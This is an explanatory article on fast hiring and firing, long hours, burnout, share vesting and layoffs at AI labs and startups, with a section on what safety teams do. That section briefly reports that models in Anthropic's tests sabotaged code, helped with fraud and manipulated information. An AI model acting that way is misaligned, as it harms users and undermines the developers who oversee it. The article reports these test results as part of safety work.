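# "Hire fast, fire fast" and high-pressure work at AI companies, and what they do to staff retention and safety work

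## What does "hire fast, fire fast" mean, and why do AI companies do it?

"Hire fast, fire fast" means filling jobs quickly, on less evidence than a cautious employer would want, and then, within weeks or months, dismissing the people who do not work out. Technology startups have argued about it for roughly twenty years, and some investors now describe it as the norm at AI companies. A few of these companies are AI labs, which train the most capable general models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many more are AI startups, young companies that build AI products and often run them on a lab's model.

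The labs' staffing habits matter to outsiders because the labs employ the people who test their models for dangerous behaviour. A policy that works for a sales team may be a bad fit for these testers.

### An older slogan

The standard advice to founders used to be "hire slow, fire fast". Harvard Business Review's *Hire Slow, Fire Fast* argues that startups under pressure to grow tend to fill seats in a hurry, then put off the awkward conversation with people who are struggling until the company needs a mass layoff. It recommends being extremely selective at the start. The furniture company Vitsoe, for example, has candidates work for a day, and turned down a man who threw his tools into a box at the end of it. If a hire still turns out to be a mistake, the essay advises the manager to end it early and kindly. Blumberg's *Hire Slowly, Fire Quickly* adds that care matters more at a small company,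 where the eleventh employee is 9 percent of the staff.

Harvey, Barnes and Wolverton, three partners at the investment firm EQT, think the AI boom has changed the hiring advice for startups. In *How AI Startups Are Redefining Company Culture to Retain Top Talent*, they write that ten years ago the adage for top startups was "hire slow, fire fast", and now it is "more like 'hire fast, fire fast'". They call speed a survival requirement. Both slogans recommend quick dismissal, so they differ on how much checking a company should do before it makes an offer.

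"Hire fast, fire fast" long predates the AI boom. *Hiring Philosophies* (2007) summarises a 2007 post by Dick Costolo, who then ran the web company FeedBurner, contrasting cautious and fast hiring. Cautious employers believed that a bad hire does more harm than an empty seat. Fast ones believed that nobody can recognise an excellent colleague before working with them day to day, so a company should hire someone who seems close enough and fire them quickly if it doesn't work out. Costolo thought fast hiring worked only for salespeople. The Star (2015), a Malaysian newspaper, called "Hire Slow, Fire Fast" outdated in Silicon Valley and gave the mantra as "Hire Fast, Fire Faster".

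NYU (2025) still teaches the cautious advice to student founders, and the founder of the AI startup Artisan gives it in TechCrunch's *Don't stop hiring humans — stop hiring the wrong humans, Artisan's founder says*. In *The Four Secrets to High-Growth Hiring*, Furber of GV, another investment firm, gives the opposite account of the change, describing fast, imperfect hiring as the old playbook and arguing that each hire now matters more because AI lets startups run with fewer people. EQT and GV both make money from startups, and neither counts how many startups follow the practice, so their essays are good evidence that investors hold these views but weak evidence of how common the practice is.

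### Hiring, firing and hours

A company can have rapid hiring, quick dismissal or long hours without the other two, though press accounts of AI companies often conflate them.

Outsiders can infer little about dismissals from rapid hiring alone. In March 2026 OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tetley (2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring* (Gairola, 2026) reported that two months earlier Altman had announced that the company would "dramatically slow down" its growth. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Altman worried that a company might hire "super aggressively" and then discover that AI could do much of the work. A company in that position might dismiss people who had done nothing wrong.

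A company that hires slowly can also fire quickly, as the older advice recommends. In a recent case of quick dismissal, the AI startup Simple AI recruited Andy Trattner, who had not applied for a job there, and fired Trattner three weeks later. Trattner bears no grudge, and argues in *This July I Was Fired From Simple AI (a deeply YC company)* (2026) that finding a mismatch in the first month is better than finding it in the ninth.

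Long hours are a separate matter from fast hiring and firing, because people can work them for years in a secure job. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta* (2026) summarises BBC interviews in which OpenAI and Anthropic staff described sprints, weeks-long pushes to finish a model or product. They said some people worked more than 90 hours in seven days during sprints. US federal law does not limit weekly hours for anyone aged 16 or over, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*.

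Long hours and quick dismissals sometimes occur together. In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, former staff of Mercor, a startup that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, described teams at their desks until 2 a.m. and scores of dismissals without notice or severance. The company replied that it bases employment decisions on performance and business needs, and that it follows the law and each person's terms of employment.

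### Turnover, tenure and shares

Turnover is the share of staff who leave in a year, whether they resign or the company dismisses them. If a company averages 1,000 employees and 150 leave, its turnover is 15 percent. Tenure is how long a person has worked at the company. Average tenure can be short because many people leave or because the company is growing quickly. In November 2015 Henry Ward, the founder of eShares (a company that manages startups' share records and is now called Carta), told staff that if managers filled 27 open posts by the end of the year, the company would have 74 people. Of these, 37 percent would have been there for less than three months and 79 percent for less than a year. These figures, from eShares' *How to Hire*, could result from hiring alone, even if nobody had left.

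Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal, such as discrimination. In practice, large companies dismiss people slowly, because managers document poor performance in case of a lawsuit. Elegant Hack's *Guts and Gory* puts the usual time at 90 days.

An AI employee who is dismissed loses more than a salary, since much of the pay comes as shares. At startups, shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, over four years. None vest before a one-year "cliff", so a newcomer dismissed in the first year loses the whole award. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of a 20,000-share award, from which someone who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, after a year 5,000 shares, and after two years 10,000.

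A vesting cliff is the time employees must work before they receive any shares. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), OpenAI halved its cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, so that new staff would take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. xAI reportedly made a similar change. *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* (Jacobs) puts OpenAI's average stock pay at about $1.5 million per employee. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) interprets the cliff's removal as a sign that OpenAI fears missing a talented recruit more than having one leave after six months with a considerable sum. Walker expects few ordinary startups to follow OpenAI.

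### The arithmetic of a quick dismissal

The case for hiring fast is an argument about risk. Let *p* be the chance that a new hire turns out to be good, *B* the value of a good hire to the company, and *C* the cost of finding and training anyone at all. A poor hire loses the company *L* a month in salary, managers' time and colleagues' wasted effort, and stays for *T* months before dismissal. The expected gain from making the hire is then

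*pB* − (1 − *p*)*LT* − *C*

and this is above zero when

*p* > (*C* + *LT*) / (*B* + *LT*).

Take *B* = 100, *L* = 5 and *C* = 10, in any unit of money. A company that needs twelve months to dismiss a poor hire should make an offer only if the candidate has at least a 44 percent chance of working out. If it can do it in three months, 22 percent is enough. Quick dismissal makes riskier hires worth making, which is why "hire fast" and "fire fast" travel together. Changing the other quantities moves the threshold as well (*C* stays at 10):

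| | Dismissal after 12 months | Dismissal after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = 100, *L* = 5 | 44% | 22% |
| *B* = 300, *L* = 5 | 19% | 8% |
| *B* = 100, *L* = 10 | 59% | 31% |

AI companies have reason to think *B* is very high for them. Ward told eShares staff that the most effective employees at a startup have twenty times the leverage of an average one. Anthropic's revenue per employee reached $6.6 million over twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That is an average, and much of the revenue goes to computing, so one more engineer does not bring in another $6.6 million. Still, the figure helps explain why a lab would rather risk a poor hire than miss a good one.

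Ward's whole case for fast hiring rests on this asymmetry. A company can see its bad hires and correct them, but it never finds out about the good people it rejected, whose potential value has no upper limit. Ward's example was Facebook, which rejected Brian Acton before he co-founded WhatsApp. Ward estimates that the mistake cost Facebook $8 billion and a board seat. Suitable candidates are also scarce. One founder, in The Verge Today's *Ai hiring frenzy startup challenges*, guesses that at most a couple of thousand people combine the technical and product skills that AI startups want, and that each has about ten offers. A company that deliberates for two months will lose them. Companies also face pressure to keep up with rivals' hiring. A founder in the newsletter maestroai says AI may make ten engineers as productive as twenty, but a competitor will hire twenty and get the output of forty.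 That founder also pays candidates for a trial week of real work before any offer, which gives some of the benefit of a short *T* without dismissing anybody.

Removing the cliff also raises *L*, an effect its supporters do not advertise. When shares vest from the first day, a poor hire costs the company equity as well as salary. The bottom row of the table shows that if *L* doubles, the company has to be choosier and a slow dismissal becomes much more expensive.

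Investors who urge founders to shorten *T* argue that *L* grows with time. In *It's Never Too Early to Fire* (2017), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the founder of the software company SuccessFactors recalls losing a top performer after leaving a weak executive in charge too long. The founder claims that two weeks is usually enough to tell whether someone is responding to criticism. The essay opens with the boast "I have never fired anyone too early", but the founder later concedes almost always giving people a chance to improve. The essay is also about senior executives, most of whom will easily find other work.

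Boasts of this kind are common. *I have never regretted firing anybody. Not once* (2011) quotes the investor Mark Suster as saying that he never regretted dismissing someone, only doing it slowly. Such boasts are poor evidence, for a reason that follows from Ward's own argument. A manager who dismisses a good employee doesn't see the work that person would have done, just as a recruiter doesn't see the career of a rejected candidate.

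The formula's most serious omission is mistaken dismissals, which are easy to add. Suppose a slow company dismisses bad hires after twelve months and never makes a mistake, while a fast one dismisses them after three months but also wrongly dismisses some good hires, from whom it gains nothing. With the first row's figures, if half of all hires are good, the fast company comes out ahead until it wrongly dismisses 45 percent of its good ones. If nine in ten hires are good, wrongly dismissing just 5 percent of the good ones cancels the whole gain. So quick dismissal helps most at a company that hires carelessly, and much less at one that can pick from the best applicants in the world, as the leading labs presumably can.

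The policy also harms people whom the formula does not count. Departing employees take knowledge of the company's systems with them. Those who stay may "walk on eggshells", as a reader commented under the Elegant Hack post, and may not bother to help newcomers who could be gone in a month. Fast hiring also takes up managers' time. In STVP (2024), a Stanford talk on startups, a speaker describes a manager who wanted new hires to start at staggered times, to avoid spending weeks on people who could not yet do the job at the expense of those who could. Dismissed employees may have given up good jobs to join. Ward argues that the alternative is worse, because cautious employers deny people the chance to try.

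### What safety teams do

Safety work at an AI lab covers research, testing and safeguards meant to keep AI systems from causing harm or acting against their developers' intentions. Researchers study why models misbehave and look for training methods that prevent it. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour under controlled conditions. In Anthropic's tests, models have sabotaged computer code, helped with fraud and manipulated information, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Other staff build the filters and access rules that keep customers from using a model for cyberattacks or weapons, or write the system card, the report a company publishes at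 release on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some investigate when things go wrong. The OpenAI safety staff whose firing Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* had worked on the inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Fast dismissal is a poor fit for these jobs. Costolo made an exception for salespeople, whose results a manager can count soonest. A safety researcher may spend months on a test that finds nothing, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the model was safe or the test was weak. A company that judges the researcher within three months will often be guessing.

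## What do former employees say about the hours and the pressure?

Calvin French-Owen, who had co-founded the data company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until the early summer of 2025. Three weeks after leaving, he posted *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), a long essay about working there. It mixes criticism with affection, and is one of the few detailed accounts of a fast-growing lab that an insider has written under their own name.

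### OpenAI as it tripled in size

When French-Owen joined, OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was already in the top 30 percent by tenure. Growth alone nearly explains that ranking, since the thousandth employee of a company that grew to 3,000 would be in the top third even if nobody had left.

He wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including communication, reporting lines, hiring and the way teams ship products. His examples are mostly small and technical. Teams had written perhaps half a dozen software libraries for the same kind of job. One large central program had become a dumping ground for code, and the automated checks on new code failed more often than he thought normal. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were in circulation before the company pushed for a launch. When he first asked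 about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI later began making quarterly plans.

He added that nearly every leader was doing a drastically different job from two or three years before. He put about 70 percent of leaders' departures down to that change alone, whereas outsiders tend to suspect feuds. The number is a guess, but he watched some of those leaders go.

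The looseness was sometimes useful. When the Codex team needed more engineers to meet its launch date, it asked ChatGPT's managers for help, and two experienced people were ready to start the next day.

Codex was also the hardest work French-Owen had done in nearly a decade. He came back early from paternity leave to join the project, and a week later OpenAI merged two teams, somewhat chaotically, to build it. About 17 people took it from the first lines of code to a public launch in seven weeks. Most nights he was up until 11 or midnight. His newborn woke him at 5:30, he was heading back to the office by 7, and he worked most weekends. The night before the launch, five team members stayed up until 4 a.m. getting the software running, then returned for an 8 a.m. announcement.

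He gave no weekly total, but five days from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. come to 80 hours. Meals, travel and time with the baby would lower that figure, and weekend work would raise it.

He called the sprint one of the highlights of his career, and joining OpenAI one of the best moves he had ever made. He wrote that he left because a former founder finds it hard to be an employee among 3,000, and that he might go back. His possible return is one reason to read his praise with some caution. Another is that he probably owned shares in the company when he wrote, since he had been there for about 13 months, long enough to pass a one-year vesting cliff. But his complaints are specific, and someone trying to flatter a former employer would have left most of them out.

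French-Owen thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than people would guess from reading its online critics. He said "a large number of people" were building safety systems, but gave no figure. In his view, most of them worked on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Some studied more theoretical dangers, such as an AI system that seeks power, but those were not the focus. Most of the safety work went unpublished, and he thought OpenAI should publish more of it.

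He worked on a product, so he saw the safety teams from outside, and only up to mid-2025. His account is decent evidence that OpenAI had many people working against misuse, but weaker evidence about the slower research into whether a model might act against its developers.

### Seventy, ninety, a hundred hours

French-Owen says the experience of working at OpenAI varies by team. Some teams sprint all the time, while others watch over large training runs or keep a steady pace. Most press reports draw on people from the busier teams.

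In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's summary, one of them, a former technical employee of OpenAI who left in 2025, worked at least 70 hours most weeks there. This person, whom the summary does not name, went in on Saturdays or Sundays to catch up or check that nothing had broken. They also described regular "crisis meetings" and performance reviews that could end in sudden dismissal. They now work at another AI startup, for 50 to 60 hours a week outside sprints.

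The comparison is better evidence than the figure of 70 alone, because someone who exaggerates their hours would presumably do so for both employers. It is still one person's experience of one job at OpenAI, which now employs thousands.

Other OpenAI and Anthropic staff told the BBC about sprints of 90 hours a week, or nearly 13 hours a day with no day off. Their accounts are easier to believe because French-Owen described something close to this under his own name and with no apparent grievance. Neither company answered the BBC's request for comment. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had encouraged other employers to experiment with a four-day week on full pay, but the former employee said OpenAI never tried one while they were there.

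Ten months earlier, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) had reported even longer hours in the Wall Street Journal article *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*. They wrote that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week, and that several compared the situation to war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said his field was trying to fit 20 years of scientific progress into two. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that "everyone is working all the time" and that the work had no natural stopping point.

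Many of these researchers said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. They also said repeatedly that they worked this way by choice, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, which summarised the Journal's report. That headline overstates how common these hours are. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) describes the people in the same report as a small circle of highly sought-after experts, some of whom earn seven figures. A few have become very rich and told the Journal they had no time to spend the money.

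It is also hard to say what counts as an hour of work for these researchers. Batson had given up social media and read colleagues' theories and experiments on Anthropic's internal chat for entertainment. Sewak spoke of using free time to explore new ideas. A researcher could reach 100 hours partly by counting evenings spent reading about a problem they love, which is tiring but quite different from fixing a broken server at 4 a.m.

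It is unclear how freely these researchers choose their hours. They could find another job within days, and the BBC's former OpenAI employee did move to a post with shorter hours. But colleagues partly compete on hours. If the rest of a team works 80 hours a week, someone who works 50 looks slow, which could put their job at risk in a company with harsh reviews. Each person may be choosing freely and still wish that everybody would stop earlier. The Journal's named researchers also worked at the labs when they spoke, and few people in that position would tell a national newspaper that they felt forced.

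Some staff at Meta told the BBC they had no real choice when managers moved them onto AI projects with little warning, which workers called being "drafted". "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," a former employee said. People described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they were off. Meta has reportedly softened the practice since, though only after it had moved many people. Its spokesperson declined to comment. Earlier, when Meta cut 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff in a memo that a smaller team would make each person "more load-bearing".

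Engineers who don't build AI models are also under strain. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that internal systems used by other teams failed more often after the company shifted processors and memory to AI projects. Engineers worked through the night to repair the systems. Shali has slept better and felt healthier since leaving. Google declined to comment.

### Startups that advertise the hours

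Some AI startups tell applicants about the hours in advance. Orosz (2025) collected examples in *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers. Job descriptions at Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps with AI, promised "Long hours, high pace". The founder of Icon, which makes advertisements, asked why anyone would work six days when they could work seven. Axios found that a startup called Sonatic had advertised an on-site job for seven days a week, with free housing and a dating service subscription. Its 21-year-old chief executive said employees would then not have to worry about housing, food or meeting people.

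This is usually called "996", a name made famous by Chinese technology companies for working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. China ruled mandatory 996 illegal in 2021, after the deaths of several workers. Fortune (2025) noted that American founders often cite competition with China as a reason for adopting it. Fortune also reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told staff working on Gemini, the company's main AI model, that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. This was a recommendation, but Google staff would find a co-founder's opinion hard to ignore.

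Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, went further and expected more than 80 hours a week, according to Orosz. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote that the company had "an extreme performance culture" and told candidates so when hiring them, to avoid surprises later. That is a fair defence for people who applied to Cognition, but Wu was writing after it had taken over another startup, Windsurf, and he admitted that Windsurf's staff had never expected to work there. Cognition offered buyouts to those who did not want such hours.

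Advertisements are better evidence of what founders want applicants to believe than of what employees do. The chief executive of Replit, another coding company, posts photographs of the team in the office at midnight, but he chooses which nights to show. A boast about hours can attract investors and put off candidates who want to be home for dinner, whether or not the office is full most evenings. Briefly's *12-hour days, no weekends*, a digest of a Guardian report, mentions a startup whose founders live in one apartment and work there from 9 a.m. until as late as 3 a.m. Founders own far more of the company than anyone they hire, so their hours may not be typical of their employees'.

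Corporate card data show signs of weekend work without relying on employees' accounts. Axios reported that Ramp, which issues corporate cards, saw a jump in weekend takeaway orders on its customers' cards in San Francisco in 2025. More people there are evidently eating at work on Saturdays. The data do not separate AI companies from others, though, or show how long anyone stayed.

Orosz thinks people accept these jobs because of the possible payout. Few would work 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than they could earn in a 40-hour job, but most would do it for one to three years in return for $10 million. Windsurf made such a sum look achievable. It launched its main product, and ten months later Google hired 40 of its staff. Orosz guesses that some engineers made more than $10 million.

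Over three years of 50 working weeks each, an 80-hour week means 6,000 more hours than a 40-hour week, so a $10 million payout is about $1,700 for each extra hour. But the payout is far from certain. If the chance of getting it is one in fifty, the expected value of each extra hour is about $33, which is less than most software engineers earn in normal working time. A founder with ten times as many shares can expect about $330 an hour at the same odds. This may be why the hours seem obviously worthwhile to founders but less so to their staff. Orosz also doubts that the hours help the companies much. Cognition's agent was among the AI tools that engineers mentioned least in the newsletter's 2025 survey, and Icon appeared to be turning into an ordinary advertising agency.

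### Burnout, and worry about the technology

In February 2026 Hieu Pham, a researcher who had earlier worked at xAI and Google DeepMind, announced that he was leaving OpenAI after a little over seven months. In his post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’*, Pham said he was proud of the work and called his colleagues "simply the best people". But he also said that the intensive work had harmed him, and that the decline in mental health he used to scoff at was "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous". He planned to take his family home to Vietnam and look for a way to recover.

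Pham didn't say how many hours he worked, and he didn't blame a manager. He had moved between three labs, so his burnout can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. His post is still strong evidence that he was too unwell to continue, since researchers have little to gain professionally from announcing this.

The Financial Times later linked this kind of exhaustion to fear of the technology. On 22 September 2026, it reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the leading models before release, had gone on sick leave with stress and were having counselling. The South Korean broadcaster SBS summarised the report in *"AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*. Unnamed sources blamed a tight testing schedule and worry about how quickly the models were improving. A former researcher at the institute said that staff who worked on cyberattacks and biological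 weapons were especially alarmed, because new models could find software flaws that people had missed and design viruses that do not occur in nature.

The institute's staff work for the government and receive no shares in the companies whose models they test, so the promise of sudden wealth cannot explain why they wear themselves out. Part of the pressure appears to come from the labs' release dates, since testers have to finish sooner when a lab wants to launch soon. *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, also relays a former employee's criticism of the institute itself, that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

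A Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that making AI safer felt like an impossible task. The employee said many colleagues were quitting or taking sick leave for their mental health, and also mentioned a dispute in April 2026, when Google staff objected to the US military using the company's models for classified work. Neither SBS nor Kommersant included a reply from the institute or the labs.

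SBS's account of Pham's post shifted its meaning. It listed him alongside two former Anthropic researchers who had warned of danger when they resigned, and reported him as saying that building extremely intelligent things comes at a price. In the post itself, Pham said he was proud of having helped to build them, and that the intensive work came at a price. That makes his complaint more about the hours than about fear of AI, although he had separately posted about feeling AI's "existential threat".

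In a 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, described a survey of people who work on problems such as AI risk, other threats to humanity's survival and animal welfare. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. About 68 percent had trouble switching off after work, 59 percent reported some experience of burnout, 52 percent said psychological difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or depression.

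With so few respondents, the burnout figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if Greenberg had drawn names at random. He did not, and people who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The respondents also included people who work on farm animals and may never have worked at an AI lab. The survey had no comparison group either. Many young academics also have trouble switching off and think about quitting, so the survey cannot separate the strain of working on AI risk from the ordinary effects of an ambitious job with weak boundaries.

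The survey's most useful finding for the labs may be about motive, as guilt troubled 56 percent of respondents. Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, said that therapists with patients in this field described a constant low-level state of emergency, in which people feel they cannot slow down. Somebody in that state will work through the weekend without a manager telling them to, and will sincerely call it a choice. Greenberg thinks this is self-defeating, because people who never rest get less done.

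### Who speaks, and what it costs them

Nearly all the people who gave their names spoke warmly about the work. French-Owen, Pham, Batson and Sewak each described exhausting hours, but also pride, pleasure or brilliant colleagues. The harshest remarks, about cut-throat reviews at OpenAI and having to quit to avoid a transfer at Meta, came from anonymous sources. Named sources may soften their accounts because an employer or future colleague can identify them, while anonymous sources may find it easier to exaggerate because nobody can check their team, manager or reasons for leaving. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger, so the safest claims are those that both groups make, such as the weekend work and the sprints that last for weeks.

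Secrecy also limits what former employees can say. French-Owen could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and OpenAI kept its internal chat in separate workspaces with different permissions. A former employee can therefore describe their own team fairly well but knows much less about other teams.

Former employees who own shares in a lab also have a financial reason for discretion, because an unflattering story about working conditions might hurt the company's reputation and reduce the value of those shares. Most people who leave a lab after a year or more own some. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, had been there for four months. Employees must stay for six before any shares vest, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he left with no Anthropic shares. He did still own shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and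 Anthropic's main rival.

A short vesting period has mixed effects on how openly former employees speak. Since OpenAI abolished its vesting cliff, a new employee who hates the hours can leave in the second month without giving up all their equity, so fewer unhappy people should feel trapped. But that person then owns some OpenAI shares, which gives them a small financial reason to keep quiet that Coxon, at Anthropic, did not have.

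## How do AI companies dismiss people?

The former OpenAI employee quoted by the BBC recalled "super cut-throat" performance reviews, which could lead to sudden layoffs, according to TechSpot. "Layoff" is an odd word here, because a company normally lays people off to remove posts it no longer wants to pay for, whereas after a bad review it removes the person and may well refill the post. AI companies do both, and they also pay some people to resign and move others into jobs they did not choose.

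The former employee's remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's review system because it leaves out how often reviews took place, how many people failed them, and whether anyone got a warning or severance pay. In TechSpot's summary, none of the people from Anthropic, Meta or Google made a similar complaint, but a short news digest could easily have omitted one.

### A written policy

Chai Research, a startup that runs an app for chatting with AI characters, has put its policy in writing. CHAI's *What is the Fire-Fast Mechanism?* begins with the observation that a small team can train only a few newcomers at once, so new staff compete for a limited number of "slots". The main cost of a poor hire is the better person who could have had the slot. The salary and the sloppy work come second. The policy then works like this:

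1. The company interviews candidates one at a time. It turns down the first 1/*e* of them (about 37 percent) and hires the next one who is better than everybody so far.
2. For up to three months, colleagues track the newcomer against explicit standards. They look at how fast the person is improving more than at where they started, and ask whether the person could be outstanding within 12 months.
3. Between five weeks and three months in, the company compares the newcomer with the expected value of a replacement. If the replacement looks more valuable, it dismisses the newcomer and reopens the slot.
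4. Anyone who fails gets two to four weeks' pay.

Between 25 and 50 percent of newcomers fail, so Chai has to hire between 1.3 and 2 people for each one it keeps.

Step 1 comes from the secretary problem, in which an employer has one job to fill, must accept or reject each candidate on the spot, and can't reverse the decision. An employer that follows the rule hires the best candidate about 37 percent of the time. It hires nobody about as often, because the best candidate was in the group it automatically rejected. Chai can dismiss a new hire within weeks, so it has little reason to automatically reject the first third of its applicants.

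Step 3 would lead to many dismissals if CHAI applied it strictly, because the company thinks talent follows a power law, with a few people producing far more than everyone else. Suppose that nine hires in ten are worth 1 unit to the company and the tenth is worth 11, so the average hire is worth 2. CHAI would dismiss those nine, since each is worth less than the average replacement. It would need ten hires on average to fill a slot for good, and at three months per failure it would wait more than two years. A sensible version of the rule would subtract what the company loses during that wait from the value of a replacement, but CHAI gives no figure for this loss. Its real failure rate is much lower than 90 percent, so either its recruits are more alike than in this example or its managers keep people the rule would dismiss.

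CHAI also reports that the best predictor of passing is whether the candidate expects to pass, and that people who fail tend to worry about how others see them. Worrying is reasonable when up to half of new hires lose their jobs, and the trial itself may cause some of it. Colleagues may also judge confident people more favorably. Still, applicants can learn from the policy what to expect, and five weeks is longer than Simple AI gave Trattner.

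### Paying people to leave

Cognition's offer to Windsurf's staff followed a chaotic month. In July 2025 OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed, largely over how much access Microsoft would get to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and top researchers, and the remaining staff didn't know what would happen to them. "People were crying," the new chief executive, Jeff Wang, said in Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025). After a weekend of negotiations, Cognition bought what remained of the company.

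When Cognition acquired Windsurf, the terms it offered Windsurf's employees looked kind. *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf* (Wu, 2025) includes a note to staff in which Cognition's chief executive promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds. Cognition would also waive their vesting cliffs and speed up vesting for the work they had already done. The chief executive said new colleagues would get the same "transparency, fairness, and deep respect" as existing ones.

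Three weeks later Cognition dismissed 30 people from the Windsurf team. It then offered buyouts of nine months' salary to the roughly 200 employees it had acquired, according to The Information's *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*. Jeff Wang told Axios that the buyouts included nine months of health care. Cognition's reason for the offer was that it expected those who stayed to work six days and 80 hours a week. "This is just the culture now," Wang said, and he wanted people to be sure it was what they were signing up for. He predicted that "the vast majority" would stay, but neither outlet reported how many did.

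Nine months' pay is generous for people who had been at the company for three weeks, and the earlier promise on vesting let them leave with the shares they had earned at Windsurf. But the choice was not entirely free, because Cognition had just shown that it would dismiss people from the team, and it had not promised nine months' pay to anyone who stayed and was later dismissed for falling behind.

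Buyouts most benefit people who can find another job within a week, because they then collect two salaries for most of a year. Cognition presumably hoped to keep its most committed people, but it was also likely to keep those with the fewest other job options.

### Mass cuts after fast hiring

Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, dismissed about 200 full-time employees in July 2025, or 14 percent of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Weeks earlier, Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, blamed Scale's own hiring in a memo quoted in the San Francisco Chronicle's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025): "We ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year." Droege wrote that this had created too many layers and confusion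 about the mission. Scale merged 16 teams in its generative AI division into five. It gave severance and paid the dismissed full-time staff until mid-September, about two months later.

The Chronicle mentions another likely cause of the cut, which is that Google and OpenAI were reportedly backing away from Scale because of its new ties to Meta. A company that is losing its largest customers needs fewer people however carefully it hired, so hiring too fast probably explains only part of the cut. Scale also planned to recruit heavily for its business and government units later that year.

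xAI swapped one kind of worker for another. In September 2025 it cut about 500 people, a third of the annotation team that trained its chatbot, Grok, by sorting and explaining raw data. According to The Decoder, xAI had just made the staff take skills tests, which were supposed to determine their future roles. It told them by email on a Friday night and ended their access to company systems the same day, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* relates. Pay continued until their contracts ended or until 30 November, so for eleven weeks at most. The company said it was replacing generalists with experts in fields such as science, medicine and finance, and would make that specialist team ten times larger.

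Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, after months of spending heavily on star researchers. On 22 October it told at least some of the affected staff that their jobs would end on 21 November and that they should not work until then. They lost their internal access but could use the month to look for another post at Meta. Capoot reports in *Meta cuts 600 jobs from artificial intelligence unit* that severance was 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each completed year of service, "minus your notice period". Someone with two years' service therefore got 20 weeks' pay in all, including pay for the month's notice.

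Meta's cut of roughly 600 AI jobs hit AI infrastructure, product jobs and its long-standing research unit, Fundamental AI Research. It left just under 3,000 people in the AI division, according to Outlook Business' *Meta to Cut 600 AI Jobs Months After Billion-Dollar Hiring Spree*, so the division lost about one in six. Alexandr Wang argued in his memo to staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that the cuts did not touch the new TBD Lab, where many of the highly paid recent recruits work. This does not fit "hire fast, fire fast", which would have put the newest people at the greatest risk.

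Meta's 2026 cut was much larger. On 23 April the company told staff that it would dismiss about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, starting on 20 May, and would leave 6,000 open posts unfilled. Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, wrote that Meta wanted to run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making", as Wagner and Ford (2026) reported in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*. Gale said Meta announced the cuts early because the plan had leaked. Nearly 78,000 employees then waited up to four weeks to learn whether they would lose their jobs.

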